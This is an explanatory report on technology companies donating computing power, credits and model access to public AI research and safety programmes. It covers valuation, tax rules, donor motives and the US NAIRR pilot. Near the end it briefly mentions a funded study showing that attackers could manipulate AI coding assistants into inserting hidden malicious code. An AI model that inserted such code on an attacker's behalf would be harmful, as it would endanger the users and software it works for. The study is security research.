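# Company donations of computing power to public AI research and AI safety programmes

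## What companies give and how its value is counted

In October 2026, eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, a partnership between industry and the US Department of Energy on AI for science (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Within a week, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had also pledged computing valued at $250 million over five years to AI safety research in Britain (The News International, 2026, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*).

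Companies that build AI models, sell chips or rent out data centres donate compute, the processing capacity that researchers need to train, run or test models. The recipients are government programmes, universities and safety researchers, who study how AI systems can fail or do harm and how to prevent it. Most of the gifts are in-kind contributions, meaning goods or services instead of cash. The donor usually announces a dollar figure, the stated value, which can differ greatly from both the gift's cost to the donor and its benefit to the recipient.

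### Why public researchers run short

AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and companies own most of the good ones. In January 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, according to Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI*. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was then one of the fastest machines open to academics. It had about 27,000 V100s, a much older chip, and the laboratory retired Summit that November. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing performance in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

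An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to the index in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Almost three years earlier, one company's plans included 350,000 of them. Renting that many for a year at the 2026 rate would cost about $9 billion, roughly the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation, which funds research in most sciences outside medicine. A customer of that size would get a discount.

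Universities cannot easily close the gap by saving up. A research grant typically pays for one project over a few years, while a large cluster needs a building, a power supply and engineers for as long as it runs, and its chips soon become outdated. According to Brookings, too few public institutions can afford the infrastructure and energy, and the shortage keeps government bodies and less wealthy universities from training language models, fine-tuning them (training an existing model further on new material) or even querying them at scale.

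### The forms of giving

A gift of hardware leaves the recipient with the most freedom. A laboratory that owns its chips can run any software on them, keep confidential data in the building and go on using them after the donor's support ends. It also has to house, power, cool and repair them, which a small university may be unable to do. Donors seem to prefer other kinds of gift. The National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes what each partner promised to the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers computing, data and models. The companies promised almost entirely access and services.

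A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Researchers can use a grant of GPU-hours to train their own model or to study the internal workings of an open-weight model (one whose numerical parameters the developer has published), but they cannot keep the hardware. The total number of hours does not determine which experiments are possible. A million hours could come as 114 chips for a year or 1,000 chips for six weeks, and only chips with fast links between them can train a large model together. The type of chip also matters. According to EconoTimes, an hour on Nvidia's newer B300 cost $10.85 in late November, nearly four times the price of an hour on an H100. NSF lists one gift of 100,000 hours of GPU access but does not specify the chip.

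Cloud credits are vouchers for one provider's computing services, and the provider normally counts them at its own prices. Microsoft promised NAIRR $20 million of credits on its Azure cloud; Amazon promised credits for at least 20 projects but gave no dollar figure. A team can spend credits on storage, several generations of chip or ready-made models, but only from that provider. A team that has built its data store and code around one company's tools may also find it costly to switch when the credits run out, a problem economists call vendor lock-in.

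Researchers given model access usually send questions through an interface and receive answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. Anthropic promised NAIRR that ten researchers on climate-related projects would have access to its Claude model, and OpenAI promised up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Such access is enough to study behaviour, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice or how its answers change with the wording of a question. Interpretability research, which traces how a model arrives at its output, needs the model's parameters and intermediate calculations, and an ordinary interface exposes neither. The company can also alter or retire the model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

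Open-weight models avoid these limits because anyone with suitable hardware can run them, whereas a closed model runs only where its developer allows it. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by Ornn, a firm that tracks computing prices, draws this distinction for commercial users, but it applies equally to science. A researcher who wants to study the inside of a network may get more use from a modest grant of GPU-hours and an open model than from a much larger credit for a closed one.

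Companies also give staff time, training and software licences. Intel offered NAIRR users technical training. NSF says Cerebras, another chipmaker, offered its scientists' time to help with "project selection, definition and success". Without such help, the chips may go unused. Brookings points out that many universities lack research scientists and technical support staff, and more GPUs do not solve that. The help also involves the donor's employees in choosing and designing the research.

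Recipients can spend cash on whatever they choose, including salaries and a competitor's chips. Nvidia's British pledge, however, will reach researchers as computing capacity rather than grant payments, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

### Stated value, marginal cost and worth to the recipient

A cash gift of a million dollars costs the donor a million dollars before tax and is worth a million to the recipient. With a gift of computing, the donor's cost and the worth to the recipient differ from each other and from the gift's stated value. The marginal cost is what the donor spends or forgoes to supply the gift. Its worth to the recipient is roughly the smallest sum of cash the recipient would accept in its place.

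The stated value of donated computing depends on the price the donor uses to calculate it, and NSF's list doesn't give the price behind any of its dollar figures. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that H100s rented for about $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in mid-2026, for functionally the same chip. A vendor compiled that range, and its extremes may not be typical. But Google's own price page lists a Google Cloud server with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 per chip. If a donor values a credit at such a list price, the credit looks nearly four times as large as it would at the late-November market rate.

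The marginal cost of donated computing depends mostly on whether the donor has spare capacity. The owner of a data centre has already paid for the chips and the building, so donating an hour on an idle chip costs little more than the electricity. If a paying customer wants the chip, the donor gives up the rent for that hour.

Which of these applied in 2026 depended on the season and the chip. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. Yet on 1 March about a quarter of the listed capacity in A100s, the generation before the H100, was unrented at the providers that Ornn tracks. By 1 September the share had fallen to a tenth. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. Days later, brokers told the same outlet, for *Some AI Developers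 Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI start-ups had more than they could use. Price data were less clear-cut, as EconoTimes recorded weekly rises for three of the four Nvidia chips it covered in late November. A donor with unsold servers can give computing time at little expense, but a multi-year pledge may fall due during either a shortage or a surplus.

When a donor has high profit margins, the price of what it gives can be far above its own cost, even if it has no idle capacity. Nvidia has kept roughly 70 to 75 cents of each dollar of revenue as gross profit in recent years, so hardware priced at $1 million costs it perhaps $250,000 to $300,000 to produce. (If Nvidia could have sold that hardware to someone else, it forgoes the full $1 million.) An additional software licence costs close to nothing. Model access falls in between, because each answer takes computing time.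 Companies bill for this access by the token, which is a word fragment. Ornn put the computing cost of two mid-sized open-weight models at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens when the servers ran at full use, and at $0.29 to $0.98 under lighter loads. Leading closed models probably cost more to run, but their developers rarely publish the figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a $1 million model credit is margin.

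A donation can be worth more or less to the recipient than its stated value. A team may value computing hours above the market rate if it could not have rented a cluster, either because none was available or because its university had no contract. Credits are worth less than their stated value to a team that would never have bought the service, or when they expire halfway through a project. Prices also change between pledge and delivery. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that GPU rents and token prices had moved in opposite directions over the year. When rents rise, a pledge in dollars buys fewer hours, while a pledge in GPU-hours still provides the same number. When token prices fall, a credit for model access buys more tokens.

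### One million GPU-hours, priced

The cloud company Voltage Park gave one million H100 GPU-hours to the NAIRR pilot, according to Grace Dille of the news site MeriTalk. That equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year. Meta's planned fleet of 350,000 H100s would provide the same number of GPU-hours in just under three hours.

Dividing a dollar pledge by the hourly price of an H100, and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives the number of H100s it would pay for over a year. At $2.95 an hour, $1 million buys about 339,000 hours, or 39 H100s for a year. At Google's list price, it buys about 90,000 hours, or ten H100s for a year.

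The million hours can be valued at several market prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two for mid-October, one from completed rentals and one from advertised rates, with the warning that they come from different samples and are not directly comparable. The cost rows below assume that a chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 15 cents an hour. If the donor has to buy new machines for the donation, the rows also assume that they cost $40,000 per chip, including server and networking, and last five years, which adds 91 cents an hour.

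| Basis | Per GPU-hour | One million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud list price, July 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $11.06 | $11.06 million |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $3.53 million |
| Rental index, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $2.95 million |
| Completed rentals, 16 October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $2.74 million |
| Assumed cost with newly bought machines | $1.06 | $1.06 million |
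| Assumed cost on idle machines | $0.15 | $0.15 million |

For idle machines, the market value is about 20 times the marginal cost, and the list price is more than 70 times the marginal cost. The 15-cent estimate of marginal cost could be too high, because an idle server draws some power anyway, or too low, because storage and user support cost extra. Even if the marginal cost were double that estimate, the market value would still be about 10 times as high.

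If paying customers are waiting for the machines, the donor's cost rises to the rent it gives up. That rent may be less than the full hourly rate, because many customers sign multi-year contracts at a discount. Ornn's analysts estimated in August that the hourly price of an H100 was 68% of the one-month price on a three-year contract and 60% on a five-year contract. If the one-month price is taken to be $2.95 an hour, the donor gives up about $2.0 million at the three-year rate or $1.8 million at the five-year rate.

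The market value of a fixed gift also changes over time. In early September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the hourly rental rate for an H100 had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month, according to Ornn's data. A gift of a million H100 hours would have gained $590,000 in value that month, though researchers could do no more with it.

### How US tax law treats the gift

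US law mostly prevents a company from deducting the stated value of donated computing time from its taxable income. Section 170 of the Internal Revenue Code allows a deduction for charitable gifts of money and property, but Treasury regulations exclude the value of donated services, and the statute excludes the value of letting someone use property that the donor keeps. GPU-hours, credits, model access and staff time probably all fall under one exclusion or the other. The donor can generally still deduct electricity, wages and depreciation as business costs, but it cannot deduct $11.06 for an hour that cost it 15 cents.

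When a manufacturer gives away its own stock, it can normally deduct only about what the item cost to make, because the law subtracts the profit it would have made on a sale. Section 170(e)(4) of the US tax code allows a larger deduction when a corporation gives new scientific equipment of its own making to a university or a tax-exempt research organisation. The corporation may deduct the cost plus half of the forgone profit, up to twice the cost. For a chip that sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make, cost plus half the profit would be $18,750, so the cap limits the deduction to $15,000. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, this saves $3,150 in tax, compared with $1,575 under the normal rule. The saving is still less than the chip cost to make.

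The conditions are narrow. The donor must hand the equipment over within two years of completing it, and the recipient must be its first user and use it almost entirely for research or research training in the physical or biological sciences in the United States. A physics laboratory would qualify more easily than a group studying the safety of language models. Since 2026, a corporation can deduct only the part of its yearly giving that falls between 1% and 10% of its taxable income. A company with $100 billion of taxable income therefore gets no charitable deduction for its first $1 billion of gifts.

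### The COVID-19 consortium of 2020

Companies and US agencies had pooled computing for researchers before the current pledges. In March 2020 the White House science office, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week (Brase, Campbell, Helland and colleagues, *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*, 2022). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, national laboratories, NASA and several universities also joined. Scientists sent proposals to a single address, a panel of experts reviewed them, and the organisers matched each successful project with a member whose machines suited the work. Membership grew to 43, and the consortium supported more than 100 projects, from studies of the virus's structure to screening possible drugs. In 2021 a federal working group proposed a permanent version, a National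 Strategic Computing Reserve for emergencies.

The consortium advertised its size in petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) rather than dollars, giving 330 at launch and about 600 later. This avoided the question of list prices but overstated the contribution in another way, because the total covered the full capacity of the members' machines and COVID-19 projects received only part of it. Summit alone accounted for about 200 of the first 330 petaflops, and it served other users throughout.

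## Why companies give: four explanations and how to tell them apart

A donation that costs 15 cents an hour on idle machines needs little justification, but executives have to answer to shareholders for a five-year pledge of chips that paying customers might want. The gift may build a market for the donor's products, improve the donor's reputation, win goodwill in government, or support research whose results the donor wants, and it can do all four at once.

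### Building a market

Researchers who learn one supplier's tools tend to keep using them, which is a form of vendor lock-in. A doctoral student who spends three years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would have to rewrite some of it for another maker's chips, and may take the same habits into a first job. The donor also gets to know possible recruits, especially when its engineers help to choose and run projects, as Cerebras offered to do for NAIRR.

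Such a gift can pay for itself with few sales, counting only those that would not have happened without it. Under the assumptions used earlier, a million H100 GPU-hours on idle machines cost the donor about $150,000. If the recipients later rent more hours at $2.95 each, and each hour again costs the donor 15 cents to supply, the donor breaks even after about 54,000 hours, or 5% of the hours it gave away. If it has to buy new machines for both the gift and the later sales, it breaks even after about 560,000 hours.

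Some gifts are more likely than others to keep researchers using the donor's products. Rented GPUs are close to a commodity, and much research code uses frameworks such as PyTorch that run on several makers' chips, so a team can switch providers fairly easily. It is harder to leave a database or model service that only one provider sells. Nvidia's chips are already the usual choice, so most researchers who receive them would probably have learned its tools anyway. A challenger such as Cerebras has more to gain from each researcher who learns its tools.

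### Reputation

Donors may also want credit from the public, their staff or their investors. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses a classification of motives by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. Generosity can raise profits by attracting socially conscious customers and ethically minded employees. Customers, staff and investors may also want a company to give on their behalf, and in effect pay for it through higher prices, lower wages or lower returns. Or executives may spend shareholders' money on causes the executives like.

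AI companies compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety, so supporting safety research might help with hiring. In-kind gifts are also useful for publicity, because companies announce the stated value of the gift, which can be many times what it cost them.

The gain in reputation is hard to isolate because a company that donates is usually also advertising, publishing research and recruiting. Bertrand and colleagues list a better public image among the benefits of giving but do not measure it.

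### Political access and goodwill

When a company gives computing power to a public programme, officials get something they would otherwise have to pay for from their budgets, and ministers get something to announce. The donor gets regular contact with the people who write or enforce rules. Even without an explicit bargain, those people may hesitate to antagonise a supplier whose computing power they will need next year.

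Bertrand and colleagues warn that when companies use charity to secure lenient treatment, the harm from weaker rules may exceed the value of the gifts. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts the industry's interests above the public's. But contact between companies and officials can also improve policy. Company engineers know things about their systems that officials don't, and an official who has used a model may write better rules for it.

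### Interest in the results

A company may fund safety research because it expects to benefit from the findings. A better method for detecting dangerous behaviour could prevent an accident with its own model, or one at a rival that would frighten customers away from the whole industry. Once researchers publish the method, anyone can use it, and one company's use does not limit another's. Economists call this a public good, and markets usually supply too little of such goods.

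Suppose five equal companies could each pay for any of five research projects, at $10 million each. The most useful project comes first, and later ones add less. Suppose also that the public gains as much from each project as the five companies do together.

| Project | Gain to each company | Gain to all five companies | Gain including the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $15 million | $75 million | $150 million |
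| Second | $8 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Third | $4 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Fourth | $2.5 million | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Fifth | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $15 million |

A company acting alone would fund the first project and come out $5 million ahead, even though its four rivals benefit without paying. It would not fund the second, because it would get back only $8 million of the $10 million it spent. If the five companies pooled their money, they would fund four projects. Counting the public's gain, all five projects are worth funding, at a total of $50 million, but the company acting alone spends only $10 million.

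Even the first project might not happen. Each company gains $5 million if it pays and $15 million if another company does, so all five may wait for someone else to pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this free-riding in AI safety, where each company benefits from safety spending but prefers that others pay for it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading developers collaborate on safety research despite their incentive to compete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring AI companies to buy cover from an insurer they jointly own, which would in effect make them join a common research venture providing "what is essentially a public good".

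Donating computing instead of cash can reduce the underfunding, because it can cost the company much less than the computing's rental price. Suppose each of the five projects consists entirely of computing worth $10 million at the late-November rental rate. On idle machines, each project would cost the company about $0.5 million, and it would gain from funding all five by itself. On newly bought machines, each would cost about $3.6 million, and the company would fund three. Real projects also need salaries, which donated computing cannot cover. Because idle capacity costs so little to give, donating it is weak evidence that a company has a strong interest in the results.

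The gains in the table are all positive, but a finding that a profitable model is unsafe may cost its developer money while helping everyone else. A company sincerely interested in safety research may still prefer some topics to others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, argues that companies may have too little reason to fund research on harms that fall on third parties, but how much they underspend is uncertain. Its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that empirical evidence on underinvestment was scarce and based its argument largely on economic theory.

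The theory does not always predict underspending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. The developer's safety work benefits all its customers, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit in fees, so it may invest too little. Competition generally pushes the customers to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks.

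*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what society as a whole should spend. Jones starts with a 1% risk of extinction and values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Across simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the best level of spending averaged above 8% of GDP.

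Jones's assumptions about the risk, and about how far money can reduce it, are guesses. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that the best level of spending was zero in about a third of the simulations. Spending 1% of GDP would cost the United States more than $310 billion a year. Nvidia's British pledge averages $50 million a year, about one six-thousandth of that, though Jones's figure covers every kind of protection, not only research. Jones also suggested to Gilson that a GPU tax could fund safety research. This would replace voluntary gifts with a compulsory contribution.

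### Do company foundations give where it helps them politically?

The best evidence on corporate giving and politics comes from other industries. Bertrand and colleagues studied 324 charitable foundations attached to large US companies from 1998 to 2014. They asked whether a foundation gave more to charities in a congressional district when the district's representative became more useful to the company. They measured usefulness by how many of the company's main lobbying issues fell under the representative's committees. For example, a bank that lobbies on credit-card fees has more reason to please a representative who has just joined the financial services committee.

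Companies might give more in districts where their employees live, and representatives from those districts might choose committees that matter to local business. To account for this, the economists compared each foundation's giving in a district with its own giving there at other times, which rules out a lasting attachment to the place as the explanation. They also controlled for changes that affected all giving to a district and for changes in each foundation's total giving. These methods cannot rule out a coincidence specific to one company and one district, such as a factory opening just as the representative changes committee.

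Companies gave more when a representative's committee seats were more useful to them. A 1% rise in the measure of usefulness went with a 0.04% rise in charitable giving and a 0.64% rise in contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC), which gives money to election campaigns. When representatives left Congress, charitable giving to their districts and PAC contributions both fell around the departure and later recovered.

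A further test used charities to which politicians had personal ties, often as board members. A charity with such a tie was more than four times as likely as a comparable one to receive a corporate grant. This could be because politicians join the boards of charities that are good at raising money, but the same foundation was also more likely to support the same charity in years when the connected politician's committees covered more of the company's issues. The chance of a grant averaged only 0.4% a year, and each additional issue raised it by about 3.5% of that average.

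Bertrand and colleagues estimate from the district results that 6.3% of corporate charity is politically motivated, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 10.4%. They assume that PAC money is entirely political and that a useful committee seat raises the value of both kinds of giving equally. Charitable giving responded 6.3% as strongly as PAC money, so they treat 6.3% of it as political. If the seat raised the value of PAC money twice as much as that of charitable giving, the estimate would double.

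6.3% of all US corporate giving in 2014 would be about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times annual PAC contributions. The method detects only giving that follows committee seats, so some of the other 93.7% may also be self-interested. The study did not measure what the companies received in return.

### Do grant recipients echo their donors?

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) looked at a later stage of policymaking. US federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and discuss them when they issue the final version. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from company foundations to about 11,000 non-profits, then tested whether a grant made the recipient more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor.

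A company and a non-profit commented on the same rule in only 0.175% of the possible combinations of company, non-profit and year. A grant in the same year or the year before raised the likelihood by 76%, after the economists controlled for each pair's usual tendency to comment on the same rules. The increase was 46% when they also controlled for year-to-year changes in how active each company and non-profit was. In that strictest test, grants made the year after a comment were not associated with commenting on the same rule. Neither a long-standing affinity between a health charity and a drug company nor a general rise in either one's activity can therefore explain the result.

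The evidence that grants change what recipients write is weaker. Using software that compares the words in two documents, Bertrand and colleagues found that comments from the same donor and recipient were more alike after a recent grant, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. The result was significant only at the 10% level, so it may be due to chance. A separate test found no link between grants and how negative the comments were. Donors may be buying opinions, or they may be paying for organisations that already agree with them to speak up. The study cannot fully distinguish between these explanations, but either practice could mislead an agency that does not know about the money.

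Agencies seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented. Their discussion of the final rule was about 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment, and controlling for the company's lobbying expenditure barely changed this. The measure covers the agency's explanation of the rule, not the legal text, so the study does not establish that the rules themselves became more favourable.

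Direct evidence of motive is rare because companies seldom publish their reasons. Bertrand and colleagues cite a leaked budget document from the Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, which listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of most of its proposed grants for 1994. The benefits listed for funding a groundwater treatment study at the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, included a possible chance to take part or see the findings early. Other entries referred openly to influence on environmental rules. The document covers only one company, so it cannot be used to judge how common such reasoning was.

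### Whether the findings apply to gifts to governments

Both studies examined grants from foundations to non-profits, so neither result applies directly to computing given to a government. A representative can take credit for a youth centre in the district. A national computing programme has no single district, although its host laboratory does, but the officials who run the programme can still take credit for the donation. Credit-taking is therefore a plausible motive here too, but the 6.3% estimate can't be used to calculate how much of the $2.4 billion pledged to the Genesis Mission is political.

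The main worry in *Hall of Mirrors* is that officials do not know about the payments. This is mostly not a problem when a company gives publicly to the government itself, but it could become one if a university group uses donated computing and later comments on a proposed AI rule, because the agency may not know who the donor was. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing a group's comments before and after it received the computing, provided the programme published its allocations by recipient, donor and date. Any estimate would be much less precise than those in the two studies, which drew on hundreds of companies, because AI computing has few large donors.

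### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation implies a somewhat different kind of gift.

| Explanation | Products | Publicity | Timing | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a market | The donor's own, preferably hard to replace | Aimed at likely users | Near product launches, or when machines are idle | Mostly free, with as many users as possible |
| Reputation | Whatever has a large stated value | Wide | After bad news, or during a recruitment drive or share sale | Popular and easy to explain |
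| Political access | Whatever officials want | Public when officials can share the credit, otherwise quiet | Near decisions on rules or contracts | The government's priorities |
| Interest in the results | Whatever the research needs, including cash or a rival's chips | Unimportant, though findings should circulate | When researchers need it | Tied to problems the donor faces |

Some of these signs are weak evidence on their own. Nearly every donor gives its own products, because they cost it less than their market price. A gift of cash or of a competitor's service is more informative, since it doesn't build the donor's market. Publicity is also a poor guide when a government announces all its partners, but a large unannounced gift would count against reputation as the motive.

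A pledge made close to a government decision about AI is weak evidence of the donor's motive, because governments now make such decisions so often that almost any pledge will fall close to one. A better test is whether pledges cluster around decisions more than they would by chance. A donor that limits its gift to AI safety may care about safety, or may be following a minister's priorities. A sincere interest in the results is harder to believe if the donor also excludes research on its own models.

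### Five questions for any case

Motives are mostly hidden, but the arrangements are often public. Five questions help in reading them.

1. What does the company give? The form of the gift matters, and so does the price behind any dollar figure.

2. Who allocates it? An independent panel makes it harder for the donor to favour likely customers, potential recruits or convenient topics. A donor that sits on the panel has some agenda influence even if it never touches the results.

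3. Whose technology does the work run on? If researchers can move their code and data elsewhere cheaply, the gift does less to build the donor's market. If they can choose among several suppliers, it does less still.

4. What are the terms? Limits on topics, expiry dates, early access to findings and control over publication all matter, as does the donor's right to withdraw. A donor that can stop the supply at short notice keeps more influence than one that has handed over hardware.

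5. How much has arrived? A company gets the publicity on the day it makes a pledge, but researchers get nothing until it delivers. The best measure is the number of GPU-hours or credits that projects have actually used, with dates.

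## The US National AI Research Resource pilot

The NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024, so there is now a record of what companies promised and how researchers used the donations.

### From a research cloud to a pilot

In 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who jointly led Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposed a national research cloud. The federal government would pay for academics to use large-scale computing and give them access to some of its data. More than 20 universities backed the idea, as did the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

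Congress responded with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force. The law gave four of the twelve expert seats to private organisations, four to universities and four to government, according to NSF. Li took one seat and Andrew Moore, who ran the AI business at Google Cloud, took another. The task force began work in June 2021 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years in its final report in January 2023.

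In October 2023 an executive order from President Biden gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* announced the launch in January 2024, with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropies as partners. The agency described the pilot as a proof of concept that would attract the investment needed for a full version. NSF had little time and no dedicated appropriation, so it relied on machines that agencies already ran and on whatever the outside partners offered.

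### What the partners promised

The table lists the largest gifts for which NSF gives a dollar figure, and three others that matter for computing. Nvidia's $30 million was for two years, according to Nvidia's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*.

| Donor | Promise | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Time on its DGX Cloud platform, software licences, workshops and expert help | $30 million, of which $24 million is computing |
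| Microsoft | Credits on its Azure cloud | $20 million |
| Datavant | Software for linking health records privately, and staff time | $2.6 million |
| Vocareum | Online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students | $2.4 million |
| OpenAI | Model credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, plus access for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions | Up to $1 million, plus up to $250,000 |
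| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | None given |
| Voltage Park | One million H100 GPU-hours, storage and staff time | None given |
| Cerebras | Up to four exaflops (four billion billion calculations per second) of AI computing, and staff time | None given |

Two more gifts, from the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network and the privacy non-profit OpenMined, are worth up to $500,000 each. The stated values total about $57 million, 87% of it from Nvidia and Microsoft. Voltage Park's hours would add about $3 million at market rates. The total is still only about 2% of what the task force had asked for.

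Nvidia reported in June 2026 that it gave each project at least four DGX nodes for at least a month. A node holds eight GPUs, and Nvidia advertised one at $36,999 a month when it launched the service in 2023. If the company valued its $24 million gift at that price, the gift would cover about 160 projects of the minimum size. Few university groups could otherwise get 32 linked GPUs to themselves for a month, so the gift may have been worth more to them than the same number of GPU hours spread across a shared machine.

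Several of the smaller promises look like ordinary customer support. AMD and Intel offered help to researchers who were already using their hardware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise proposed discounts on supercomputing if the pilot expanded. Palantir offered access to software already running at the National Institutes of Health, where it had supported a large health-data project since 2020. Nvidia said it would benefit by using insights from researchers on its platform to improve its technology. All this fits the market-building explanation but is weak evidence for it.

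### How a project gets computing

Researchers at US universities, non-profits and government bodies may apply, as may start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most resources are open to non-citizens who work in the United States. Projects must involve AI. NAIRR does not fund salaries or other research costs, and it expects applicants to have funding already.

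That condition makes access depend on ordinary research grants. NSF began cancelling grants en masse in April 2025, including some for work on deepfake detection and other AI topics, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). A group that loses its grant may have no one left to use the free computing.

A full request runs to three pages. Applicants describe the research, estimate the computing they need, say how much technical help they want and list the team. Many seem to struggle with the estimate, judging by *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), which tells applicants to show their arithmetic. One example it rates as excellent starts with the 500 GPU-hours that an earlier training run needed and builds up to 200 runs, split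 between Nvidia GPUs and Intel's AI chips.

At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, and whether the project needs NAIRR's resources. A matching committee then assigns approved projects to machines or services. Every resource provider, including the companies, has a representative on this committee. The committee can reduce the amount of a resource a project receives or move the project to a different resource, because a reviewer suggested it or because the requested resource is full.

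Applicants hear the outcome within three months, and getting onto the system takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants then have up to 12 months to use the allocation, and they must file progress reports and make their results public. NAIRR's website lists each project's leader, title, abstract and resources. A quicker route, with a decision in two weeks, covers small trials of up to three months on a single resource.

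Only applicants who ask solely for government-funded machines can choose to hide their proposals from non-government partners, so the companies on the matching committee apparently see the rest. A team that planned to use OpenAI's credits to look for dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models would presumably have to show the company its plan beforehand. OpenAI set aside credits for this kind of research, so it may well welcome the work, but a researcher who expected an unflattering result might still hesitate to apply.

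Michael and Middelkoop do not describe a formal donor veto, and neither does *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). A company might not need one, since its representative could tell the committee that the company had no capacity for a project, and the other members would have trouble checking. But reviewers judge the science before the committee meets, so a donor would find it hard to push through a weak proposal that suits its business.

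In 2025 NAIRR added "Deep Partnerships", a route that gives donors much more influence over the research agenda than a place on the matching committee does. A company works closely with researchers on selected projects, and the topics, deadlines, review times and expectations vary by company. The researchers can draw on company engineers who know the hardware far better than university support staff do.

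### How many projects, and how many on safety

In June 2026 Nvidia credited the pilot with more than 700 projects, while NSF's own programme page still listed more than 600. The two figures seem to differ mostly because they date from different times. Nvidia's covers the whole pilot, including projects that never used its hardware. OpenMined's *One Year In* reported that the count had passed 250 by the pilot's first annual meeting in February 2025. Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* put it at nearly 600 around the start of 2026, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gave more than 600 research teams that spring. By September NSF was reporting more than 800 projects. A figure of about 900 also circulated that month, but it includes educators.

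None of these totals separates out AI safety. Anyone could classify the published abstracts to work out a figure, but it would depend heavily on whether privacy, reliability and cybersecurity count as safety. The first 35 projects, chosen in spring 2024, included some on the safety of language models, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Two of the five projects that NSF featured in its two-year update are also close to AI safety. In one, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The other, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, lets scientists examine the internal computations of large models. NSF picked those five to make a good impression, so they are weak evidence about the other several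 hundred.

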